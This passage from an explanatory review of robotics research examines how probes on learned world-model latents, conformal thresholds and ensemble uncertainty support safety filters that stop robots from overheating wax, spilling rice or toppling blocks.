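Dividing by H(Y) puts the result on a scale where 1 means that the input determines every label and 0 means that the probe does no better than always predicting the overall rate of unsafe states. If one state in ten is unsafe, the colour camera's score of 0.221 corresponds to a drop in uncertainty from 0.325 to 0.253 nats, and the infrared camera's 0.801 corresponds to a drop to 0.065. An overconfident probe's mistakes lower its score sharply, so Kim and colleagues first divide its raw outputs by a constant that they fit on the calibration recordings.

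The inequality gives only a lower bound on the information in the input. A high score is good evidence that the information is there, but a low one may just mean that the probe is too weak to extract it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) therefore argues for using the best probe available, since a better probe gives a tighter bound. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) likewise attributes the shortfall of linear probes to their limited capacity. The 0.221 alone therefore does not prove that colour images lack the temperature. Stronger evidence comes from the comparison with infrared, where the same simple kind of probe did well, and from the fact that wax can heat up without looking different.

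A simulation in the same study removes most of the remaining doubt. A vehicle heats up inside a circular hot zone, and colour images show the damage only after it has left. The researchers trained world models on 4,000 random drives from starting points all over the area, but the normalized mutual information was still only 0.182 for the colour images, against 0.909 for infrared. By design, the colour images don't show the vehicle's current heat while it is in the zone, so training on more drives would not supply that information.

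### Why the pan stayed on the hotplate

Kim and colleagues then built a safety filter on each wax model. A classifier gives every latent state z a margin r, positive if it judges the state safe and negative if not. From these margins the filter learns a value for each action a:

Q(z, a) = min{ r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. The value is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it takes action a now and the safest available actions afterwards. The arm's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate. When the value of leaving it there fell to 0.3 or below, the filter was supposed to switch to the action with the highest value.

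With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of them.

The linear probe overlooked danger, but the classifier behind the camera-only filter mostly made the opposite mistake, classifying safe outcomes as unsafe. When the world models predicted 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings, both versions missed about a fifth of the unsafe outcomes. But the camera-only version also classified 17 percent of the safe outcomes as unsafe, compared with 0.4 percent for the version with infrared. In one recording, the arm lifts the pan off the heat. The camera-only model predicted the rising pan correctly but still classified the result as overheating. If the filter predicts failure whether the arm lifts the pan or leaves it, it has no basis for choosing to lift.

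The probe and the classifier probably err in different directions because their training weights safe and unsafe states differently. The probe's training counts every state equally, so the many safe states dominate. The classifier's training averages the loss within each class first, which gives the few unsafe states as much weight as all the safe ones. The classifier also works on a latent state that includes earlier images and actions. A tester who compared only miss rates would have found the two wax models equally good, although one let the wax burn in most trials.

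In the vehicle simulation, the camera-only filter learned to stop inside the hot zone, where the images never showed any damage, while the filter with infrared drove out of it.

### Detecting a spill and predicting one

For the rice task, the researchers recorded 650 pouring and tilting motions above a plate, half of them with an empty bottle. They used a colour camera and a touch sensor on the arm's finger. A moment counted as unsafe once more than five spilled grains were visible in the colour image, so the labels for this task come from the camera itself. The camera probe reached an accuracy of 0.994, a balanced accuracy of 0.988 and a normalized mutual information of 0.962. A probe using touch alone reached a normalized mutual information of only 0.221, since feeling a bottle's weight does not reveal whether rice is on the plate.

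These scores measure how well the models recognize a spill that has already happened, but a safety filter has to act before the spill. To test prediction, Kim and colleagues gave the arm a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it. The policy proposed movements in chunks of 16 steps, and the world model predicted the outcome of each chunk. The researchers recorded the highest failure probability along the predicted path, let the arm carry out half of the chunk regardless of that probability, and repeated the procedure. Over 50 trials, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for one such chunk.

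A full opaque bottle looks like an empty one, so the camera-only model could not tell them apart, but it could have been less confident. The recordings contained equal numbers of each, so a predicted probability near one half would have been sensible for a steep tilt.

A harder held-out test did not reveal the problem either. The two rice models predicted outcomes 16 steps ahead with nearly the same accuracy, about 98 percent, and disagreed on only about one sample in a hundred. The model with touch was right in three quarters of those disagreements. Most of the held-out stretches were probably easy, because they either began with rice already on the plate or contained no pour. The camera-only model is weak in the short stretch just before the first grains fall, which barely affects an average over whole recordings.

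### Infrared training and a lower threshold

The fix for the wax model uses the infrared camera only in training. The encoder still receives only colour images, but the model must reconstruct both the infrared and colour images. With a filter built on this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera.

The model had not learned to measure temperature from a single image. Its encoder's normalized mutual information was 0.15, no better than before, and the filter intervened at widely scattered temperatures, often too early. But the model had become better at predicting the effects of actions, and now predicted that lifting the pan leads to safety. That part of the original failure could therefore be fixed without a new sensor at run time. The sequence of images and actions contained useful information about heating and cooling, which the model had not retained when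 trained on colour images alone.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found the same effect in a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in stiffness. They fitted linear probes and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. A model that received touch data but did not have to predict them gave an R² of about zero for stiffness. A model that received only images but had to predict touch reached 0.43. Stiffness slightly changes how an object moves, and training the model to predict touch made it preserve that information. On recordings of a real robot, however, an image-only model trained to predict force gave an R² of −0.21 for contact force, compared with 0.88 when the model also received force readings. Extra supervision can only bring out information that the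 images already contain.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter stops the arm. They deliberately produced 50 spills and recorded the highest failure probability the model had predicted for each chunk that caused a spill. For a target miss rate of 12 percent, conformal calibration sets the threshold at the 45th highest of these 50 values. This was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so without touch the filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2 percent or more.

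The camera-only robot then spilled in 14 percent of trials, close to the target. It also became much less useful. Tilting an empty bottle is harmless, but the filter allowed it in only 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the model with touch. The new threshold added no information about the bottle's contents, so it could reduce misses only by causing many more false alarms.

The excess over 12 percent could be due to chance. With 50 independent spills in each calibration set, the true miss rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a warning system can reach a guaranteed miss rate of ε with as few as 1/ε examples. Eight spills would be enough for 12 percent, but the standard deviation would grow to about 10 points.

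### Missing information or a new policy

The wax probe had low balanced accuracy on recordings by the same operator who had supplied its training data. The policy had not changed, so policy shift cannot explain the result. The cause is less obvious when a probe scores well on old data and badly on data from a new policy. The new policy may have led to states where the probe decodes the latent incorrectly, or where the latent doesn't contain the information.

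A tester can separate these cases by fitting a second probe on labelled data from the new policy. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, did this for Pi0, a network that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. They trained it on a series of simulated tasks and then changed conditions such as the lighting, the camera angle and the arm's starting position. Their linear probes read the positions of the gripper and of the object it handled. Probes fitted in the original scenes did well there but failed in the altered ones, where the median R² for the object's position was below −1. New probes fitted in the altered scenes recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the network still held information that the old probes could no longer read. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern for probes that predict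 whether a language model's answer is correct. These probes worked well when fitted and tested within a single dataset but transferred poorly between datasets.

| Old data, old probe | New data, old probe | New data, refitted probe | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The latent lacks the information under both policies |
| Good | Poor | Good | The latent has the information, but the old probe misreads it |
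| Good | Poor | Poor | The latent lacks the information in the new states |

More labelled data from the new policy would help in the middle case but do little in the other two. The refitted probe needs enough unsafe examples of its own, or it will look poor simply because it had too few.

When the refitted probe also does badly, the fault may lie in the encoder or in the sensors. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe with a ceiling, the best prediction possible from the model's full input. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies and then changed the kind of data. The probe's R² for a quantity the networks had to infer fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to the ceiling, the probe did as well as before, so its lower R² was not evidence of a damaged representation.

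The policy can also limit how accurate a probe can be. In the pushing simulation of Tan and colleagues, drag is observable only when an object glides freely. A network trained on the raw sensor data recovered drag almost exactly from glides, but reached an R² of only 0.41 on stretches dominated by contact. If a policy kept constant contact with the object, drag would therefore be hard to learn from its recordings with any encoder.

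The corresponding check for the wax is to train a strong network directly on sequences of colour images. If it also failed to predict overheating, the robot would need another sensor. If it succeeded, that would mean the encoder is discarding useful information, as in Mootz and colleagues' example with the block. The result with infrared supervision suggests that both are partly true, and that colour images show the effect of lifting the pan but not the exact moment the wax gets too hot.

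### Spills unlike the 50

The calibrated rice threshold depends on new spills being exchangeable with the 50 the researchers produced, which all came from one pouring policy. A bottle that slips from the gripper, or that the arm jerks sideways, might spill after the model predicted a spill probability below 0.02. If one spill in ten were like this and the model missed them all, the overall miss rate would rise from 12 to about 21 percent.

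In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a simulated quadcopter that flies between pillars it cannot detect. They calibrated an alarm on 25 crashes for a miss rate of 5 percent, then changed how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room, and so which pillars it tended to hit. The miss rate depended much more on whether the 25 crashes included both sides than on the proportions. When both sides were included, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent for every new mixture. When the crashes came from only one side, it climbed steeply as crashes on the other side became more common.

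How engineers use the alarm also matters. Without protection, the quadcopter crashed in 52 percent of runs. Feldman and colleagues first let the original planner fly and switched to a backup controller when its plan entered a region the alarm flagged, which cut the crash rate to 14 percent. When they instead made the planner avoid the flagged regions at all times, it still crashed in 32 percent of runs, mostly at the corners of obstacles, just outside those regions. The planner had changed its route, and the new crashes no longer resembled the 25 recorded ones.

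The rice filter is closer to the backup design, because the pouring policy runs unchanged until the filter stops it. Until then, the policy is heading toward the same kind of spills as the 50 in the calibration set. If engineers retrained the policy to keep the predicted spill risk below 0.02, every remaining spill would be one the filter lets through.

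## Probes tested on observed states and used on imagined ones

The wax probe's 87 percent accuracy was measured on real images, but a planner or safety filter applies its probe to imagined latents. Let p be the probe, z_H the observed latent H steps from now, and ẑ_H the imagined latent for the same step. A held-out score compares p(z_H) with the truth, while the robot acts on p(ẑ_H).

A probe's answer for an imagined latent can be wrong for two reasons. First, the world model may predict the wrong future, such as a pan cooling when the real one keeps heating. The probe then reads that prediction correctly, but its answer is still wrong about the real pan. Second, the model may predict roughly the right future but represent it with a vector unlike any the encoder produces, which the probe misreads because its training data contained no such vectors. Testing the probe on observed latents measures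 neither error.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a condition under which a classifier's answer survives the change from observed to imagined latents. The classifier in that work judges whether one state is reachable from another, but the argument also applies to a safety probe. Suppose the probe's score for an observed latent is on the correct side of zero by at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance in latent space. If the imagined latent is within a distance δ of the observed one, the two scores differ by at most Lδ. The answer therefore stays correct if

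Lδ < γ

With γ = 0.5 and L = 2, the imagined latent can be almost 0.25 away without changing the answer. States close to a violation usually have the smallest γ, so prediction errors will tend to flip the answers for those states first.

The distance δ can become large. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured it for a model of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. They scaled it so that 1 is the average distance between the latents of two unrelated states. The imagined latent was 0.39 from the observed latent for the same moment after 39 steps, and close to 1 by the end of the 200-step test. Chaotic systems amplify small errors, so a robot's imagined latents may drift more slowly.

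### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call their measure of this drift latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode, let the world model predict H steps ahead using the recorded actions, and compare the result with the latent that the encoder computes from the real observations. Over many episodes,

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

An LRC of 100 percent means the predictions are exact. Computing LRC requires neither labels nor a probe. A high LRC is not enough by itself, because an encoder that discards most of the scene can produce latents that are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fit probes to check that the latents contain the physical state.

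Their CartPole experiment with noisy transitions shows that probes are not enough either, since the probes stayed perfect while reward fell. Another version kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed, but the reward could stay high. A low LRC is therefore a warning about the imagined latents, not proof that the planner will fail.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three kinds of trained world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWM is the LeWorldModel of Maes and colleagues. The tasks were Pendulum and CartPole, where the controller swings a pole upright, and Reacher, where it steers a two-part arm to a target. Each model was trained four times on images and four times on the true physical state. They tested every model on recordings of their random controller,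 whose behavior did not match that of any trained controller.

The probes did well on positions, with errors that in most conditions were 0 to 7 percent of the error of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels. For velocities, the errors were 3 to 22 percent of the control's. One image shows where a pole is, but its speed has to be inferred from several images.

The imagined latents were much less reliable. In CartPole, the predictions of all three image-based models diverged from the real movement within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. One version of TD-MPC2 received a single image and the true velocities. A probe recovered the velocities with an error of 1.8 percent, and the controller earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of the version trained on the true state. But LRC fell from 79.5 percent at 10 steps to 5 percent at 30. The controller could still succeed because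 it plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of what follows.

In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a probe much as a safety filter would. They removed TD-MPC2's learned reward, value and policy, and fitted a probe that decoded each imagined latent into a physical state. A planner then chose the actions whose decoded states came closest to the goal. With a long enough planning horizon, models trained on the true state scored about 900 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole. Models trained on images reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both kinds of model solved Reacher, where looking one step ahead was enough.

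Because recordings from the random controller could have made the models look worse than they are in normal use, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the tests on episodes from each model's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case but one. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since R² compares errors with the variation in the data, and a controller that holds a pole upright produces little variation. The exception was image-based LeWM on Reacher. Its LRC collapsed within a few steps on the random controller's recordings but levelled off near 70 percent on recordings from its own controller, so this model's test result would depend on which policy supplied the data.

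These three tasks are simple and deterministic, and other world models may behave differently. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on the physical states of 30 tasks, reward showed no correlation with LRC at 30 steps. In most of the two-legged walker tasks, reward was close to the maximum and LRC was close to zero.

### What this could mean for a speed limit

In CartPole, prediction errors grew with the speed of the cart and the pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured errors in speed and did not test a safety predicate, so the example below extrapolates from their result and uses invented numbers.

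Suppose the predicate is "the cart moves slower than 2 metres per second". The probe's speed errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s in slow states and 0.3 m/s near the limit. If 95 percent of the test states are slow, the average standard deviation is about 0.06 m/s. An engineer who relied on that average would expect the probe to miss a cart moving at 2.1 m/s about 5 percent of the time, but the actual miss rate is 37 percent.

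To bring it down to 5 percent, the engineer would have to set the alarm at about 1.6 m/s, which would also stop many carts well within the limit.

The probe may also tend to underestimate high speeds, and so miss violations of a speed limit. A probe trained on squared error learns to output the average speed of the training states that share a latent. If a latent fits several speeds and the high ones are rare, this average is closer to the common lower speeds. A classifier trained directly on the limit, with extra weight on violations, could make different mistakes. The miss rate for a speed limit therefore has to be measured on imagined latents of fast carts.

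### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

Some safety filters rely on ensemble disagreement to detect imagined futures that the model cannot predict well. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement tracks the error over a long rollout. They used two versions of Dreamer's recurrent world model on four simulated tasks: CartPole and controlling a running cheetah, a hopping robot and a running two-legged walker. They trained each model five times per task, along with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent.

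From each training run, the researchers selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. The model imagined ten 50-step rollouts from each state, with its policy choosing actions from the imagined latents. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with those decoded from the imagined latents.

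The position error grew in both groups. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the imagined body was moving further from the simulated one.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect. The transition network has learned the movements that are common in its training data, and from an unusual latent it tends to predict a next latent that is more like the common ones. After a few steps, the rollout has returned to a region with plenty of data, where all five networks agree. Their predictions may well be correct for the imagined latent, but that latent no longer describes the real robot. If a walker stumbled, for example, the model might predict that it would regain its stride. A probe for "the walker is upright" would then correctly read the imagined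 latent as safe, and because the networks agreed, the filter would have no sign that the real walker was falling.

The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative. The measurements of disagreement are stronger evidence, though some of the fall in disagreement from unfamiliar states would be expected anyway, because the researchers picked those states for their extreme disagreement and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This selection can't explain the results from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low as the error grew. The decoder may also have misread some imagined latents, which would exaggerate the error in the predicted movement.

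Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models learn their latent space, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve the problem. If the cause is instead a lack of data on unusual states, collecting more should help. In a similar cheetah task, by contrast, a model that predicted physical states directly, without a learned latent space, produced unstable rollouts from unfamiliar states and its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was at least visible.

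### Readable information that goes unused

A probe can also be right about a latent state even when the rest of the system uses the same information poorly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Push-T, a simulated task where a controller pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The researchers trained LeWorldModel with different additional objectives and fitted linear probes to each version.

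| Additional training objective | State, R² | Action, R² | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| Infer the action between two latents | 0.89 | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Infer that action and one towards a goal, plus reward and value estimates | 0.89 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| Infer that action and one towards a goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 92.7% |

The probe scores differ by about 0.03 at most, while success rates differ by 43 percentage points. The planner ranks plans by the straight-line distance between the imagined final latent and the latent of the goal image, and does not use the probes. A latent space can encode the block's position and still place a bad outcome closer to the goal than a good one.

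To check this, Wang and colleagues ranked 64 random plans by latent distance and by their real outcome. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the basic model and about 0.41 for the best one. The correlation was just as high for the version with 64 percent success, so the ranking of random plans explains only part of the difference in success. Each version was also trained only once, for a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the best version succeeded in 98.7 percent of trials, compared with a published 96 percent for LeWorldModel. The probes did reveal a serious fault in the version trained without the term that keeps latents from becoming alike. Its R² for the state was −6.14, and its success rate fell to 2 percent.

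A planner that scored its plans with a probe would avoid this problem with distances. It would still depend on the model's forecasts, which can fail to account for a quantity that the probe reads well. Tan and colleagues showed this in their pushing simulation. Drag slows a gliding object, so more drag should mean a shorter glide. They gave one model extra training targets that made mass, stiffness and drag easier to read. A linear probe then read drag almost perfectly from the model's latents, but the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag. A linear probe recovered drag only weakly from another model, yet that model's predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

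One example is the predicate "the object stops before the edge of the table". An object with little drag glides far, but the first model would predict too short a glide. Even if a probe on the current latent correctly detected low drag, a probe on the imagined latent could wrongly indicate that the object would stop in time.

The extra targets also raised the probe's R² for mass, from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect of a push did not fall. Tan and colleagues then froze the model and trained new prediction networks on its latents. A network trained to predict the future latent captured 18 percent of the true influence of mass on the push, while one trained on the difference between pushing and not pushing captured 60 percent. The latents therefore contained usable information about mass, but training on future latents did little to make the network use it. These models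 were small and received the object's true position and velocity, which a robot with only a camera would have to estimate.

*Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether TD-MPC2 learned a pendulum's laws of motion. The model's predictions matched the simulator under some conditions, most consistently ten steps ahead, but intervention tests did not establish that it had learned those laws.

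### Training the probe on imagined latents

Engineers can reduce the mismatch by training the probe on the kind of latents it will be used on. *Predictive but Not Plannable* does this for its classifier of reachable states. Shah and Shrestha did it for a decoder that turns latents back into waves. During training, they had the model predict 128 steps ahead, decoded every imagined latent and penalized the difference from the true wave. Forecast error then stayed below a fixed threshold for 6.97 time units, up from 3.87.

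Part of the gain came from better decoding. For imagined latents at a distance of 0.3 from the observed ones, the new decoder's error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the old one. The new training also changed the encoder and the predictor, so the imagined latents drifted somewhat less.

Imagined latents can be readable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained a decoder to turn LeWorldModel's latents back into images, using observed latents first and then imagined ones. The images from imagined latents were only moderately worse and preserved the main shapes and the agent's position. The robot's controller still failed, which the paper attributes mainly to the controller's high-level planning. A clear image can also show a future that will not happen, so the forecast can be wrong even when the latents are readable.

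Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, trained a failure probe on imagined latents and tested it on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to grasp a cup, a box, a pencil or a towel, with about 250 labelled attempts per task for developing the probe. Half a second before the gripper closed, the world model used the planned actions to predict the latent one second ahead, just after the grasp. A linear probe then estimated the chance of failure from this imagined latent. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the robot paused for five seconds and then completed the grasp anyway, so the researchers could see whether it failed.

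In 50 live trials per task, balanced accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.90. Over all four tasks, the probe missed 12 of 94 failures and raised false alarms on 13 of 106 successful grasps. Zheng and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the observed latent from before the grasp. The probability that a probe gave a failed grasp a higher score than a successful one was 0.90 to 0.97 with imagined latents and 0.83 to 0.86 with observed ones, so predicting the outcome added useful information. They did not train a probe on observed latents from after the grasp and apply it to imagined ones, which would have directly measured how much the mismatch reduces accuracy.

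The prediction covered only one second. The training recordings already included attempts by the same kind of policy, and nearly half of the live grasps failed, so the probe was not tested on a new policy or on rare failures.

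## Failures missing from the training data: a car, a block stack and a Jenga tower

Some failures never appear in a robot's recordings. A Jenga tower can collapse in many ways, and an operator collecting training data will see only a few of them. A safety filter must still determine which actions to allow when the robot comes close to a failure that was never recorded.

### From a failure probe to a safety value

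A robot can no longer prevent a spill once a camera shows sweets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore introduces LatentSafe, a filter that intervenes when a failure is about to become unavoidable. Kim and colleagues' wax filter has the same design, in which a failure probe ℓ gives each latent state z a margin that is negative if the state is a failure. The probe needs labels, so for the real robot, one researcher went through 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours and marked where each failure began.

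From these margins the filter learns a safety value V:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state predicted after action a, and the value is the lowest margin on the safest path. Suppose the margin is 0.8 now, and the safest path leads through margins of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. The value is −0.2, so the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does, even though the robot is safe now.

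A latent state has hundreds of numbers, too many for an exact solution. Nakamura and colleagues approximated V by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, with a slightly different equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

With γ at 0.9999, the present margin counts a little more than before, and repeated updates settle on a single solution.

The backup policy takes over whenever the task policy's next action would lead to a latent state with a value at or below a threshold ε. It then chooses the action that leads to the highest value. In theory ε can be zero, but the researchers set it to 0.3 on the real robot.

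In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others. The task showed the difference between a failure that has happened and one that can no longer be avoided. In one recording, the failure probe gave a negative margin only at step 28, when the outer blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 starts, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36 to 20 percent.

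Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated car, for which they could compute which states were safe. The car moves at 1 metre per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 50 centimetres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 80 centimetres, so it has to start turning well before the obstacle. The world model learned from images of 2,000 drives with random steering. LatentSafe's backup policy stayed safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could. A version that received the car's true position and dynamics stayed safe from 246. LatentSafe misclassified about 1 percent of unsafe states as safe and about 3 percent of safe states as unsafe.

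Those drives covered the arena well, including the obstacle. In another test, the training data contained only straight stretches and left turns. LatentSafe then classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. It erred towards caution because the data lacked the turns needed to escape.

Training data that lack a failure can have the opposite effect. The value equation takes the maximum over actions, so if the model wrongly predicts that one action leads to safety, that prediction sets the value.

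The real arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, and 150 of its training recordings contained spills. A policy that had learned a risky grip spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated all the bags alike while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that the model needs some unsafe training data to predict them.

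### The car that jumps to safety

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model for a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle and a rectangular zone. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When they gave the model a series of actions that steered the car into the rectangle, the predicted images showed the car reaching it and then, in the next image, standing in a safe place elsewhere.

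The model had never learned what a car inside the rectangle looks like, so its prediction jumped back to a familiar scene, much like the attractor effect that Berger and colleagues described. The value equation would count this jump as a way to escape, so the filter would let the car drive into the rectangle.

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds a test of whether the model has seen enough data to make the prediction. They freeze the world model and train an ensemble of five or ten separate networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a bell curve, with a mean for its best guess and a width for the randomness it expects. The score u measures how far the K curves disagree:

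u = H(average of the K curves) − average of H(each curve)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Seo and colleagues use H(p) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx, which is quick to compute for bell curves.

The subtraction separates missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. Suppose two networks predict mean positions 10 centimetres apart. If each predicts random variation with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, their curves overlap heavily and the score is 0.12. If each predicts a standard deviation of only 2.5 centimetres, the curves barely overlap and the score is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. The variance of the two means would be the same in both cases.

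The score has to take the action into account, because the predicted latent state after the jump looks entirely familiar and only the step that led there is unusual. When Seo and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a test of whether the latent state alone was familiar, the filter detected just 56 percent of the unsafe states in a similar car task.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

UNISafe counts a step as unfamiliar when its score exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues calibrate this threshold on whole trajectories because neighbouring steps of one drive are not exchangeable. For the car, they set aside 500 drives, took the 95th percentile of the step scores in each drive, and set the threshold at the 476th smallest of these 500 values. For a new drive from the same source, there is then at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 5 percent of the steps score above the threshold.

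Setting the threshold from the highest score of each drive would have bounded the chance of any false alarm during a drive. But a few noisy scores would then have pushed the threshold up, and the filter would have accepted more unfamiliar steps.

The failure probe's margin and the score are then combined into a new margin:

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(threshold − u) }

The constant κ is positive, so a step with a score above the threshold gets a negative margin, as a known failure does. The filter learns its safety value from this new margin and avoids actions that would later force it into unfamiliar steps.

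This design gives some protection against the attractor effect. A path's value is its lowest margin, so one high score at the moment of the jump is enough to give the path a low value, even if every later step looks familiar. While the robot is running, UNISafe checks a single step from an observed latent. But its training uses imagined rollouts of up to 30 steps, where an error that builds up gradually may never produce a high score, as in the tests by Berger and colleagues.

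If even the backup action scores above the threshold, the robot can stop and ask for help. In a demonstration with Jenga blocks, it continued when the target block had a new colour and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### A thousand safe drives

For the hardest test of the idea, Seo and colleagues trained UNISafe on 1,000 car drives that never entered the forbidden area, so the filter could recognize the area only because it was unfamiliar. It correctly classified 93 percent of the safe states and 95 percent of the unsafe ones.

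Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the misses from 5 to 57 percent of the unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 barely changed the misses but doubled the false alarms to 15 percent. The calibration drives contained no failures, so the procedure could not have detected a threshold that was too high.

In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data combined 1,000 expert drives that stayed safe with a varying number of random ones. Seo and colleagues compared the two filters as classifiers of safe and unsafe states:

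| Random drives added | Unsafe states in the data | Accuracy of the failure probe | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without random drives, the training data contained no failures, yet the failure probe was 82 percent accurate. A probe that always predicted "safe" would be about as accurate, because the obstacle fills about a fifth of the arena. The LatentSafe filter built on this probe had a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84 percent with the same data. With 500 random drives, UNISafe's ensemble no longer made a difference.

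Averaging over easy cases also hid the difference between the filters. With 50 random drives, Seo and colleagues let each backup policy steer from about 10,000 starting states. LatentSafe kept the car safe in 98 percent of them and UNISafe in 97 percent. They then selected 181 states in which the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it. LatentSafe succeeded in 63 percent of these and UNISafe in 82 percent.

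In UNISafe's obstacle task, the car could safely drive out of the arena, but the model had no data from outside it, so the filter would have treated every exit as a failure. Seo and colleagues prevented this by using the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the arena. A robot in an unfamiliar but harmless place would not have this information.

### Pulling a block from a stack

The next task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The simulated arm used two cameras and its own joint sensors. Seo and colleagues recorded 3,000 runs of a policy that often failed, trained the filters on them, and then ran the same policy from 1,000 random starts with each filter supervising it.

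| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain variance as its score | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe avoided a third of the failures that remained with LatentSafe, but it overrode about 38 percent of the policy's actions, compared with 7 percent for LatentSafe. The variant with plain variance had the fewest failures, but its two-point lead could be due to chance over 1,000 runs. It also left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished because it intervened in response to ordinary randomness as well.

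Training on safe data alone worked much less well here than it had for the car. A filter was trained on 1,500 successful runs and no failures, so that it would treat any failure as unfamiliar. It failed in 28 percent of runs.

Seo and colleagues then tested the filter with a new policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. This is one of the few direct tests of a filter under policy shift. They also tried both policies on blocks with different sizes, weights and friction.

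| Policy and blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, standard blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation policy, standard blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Original policy, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation policy, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

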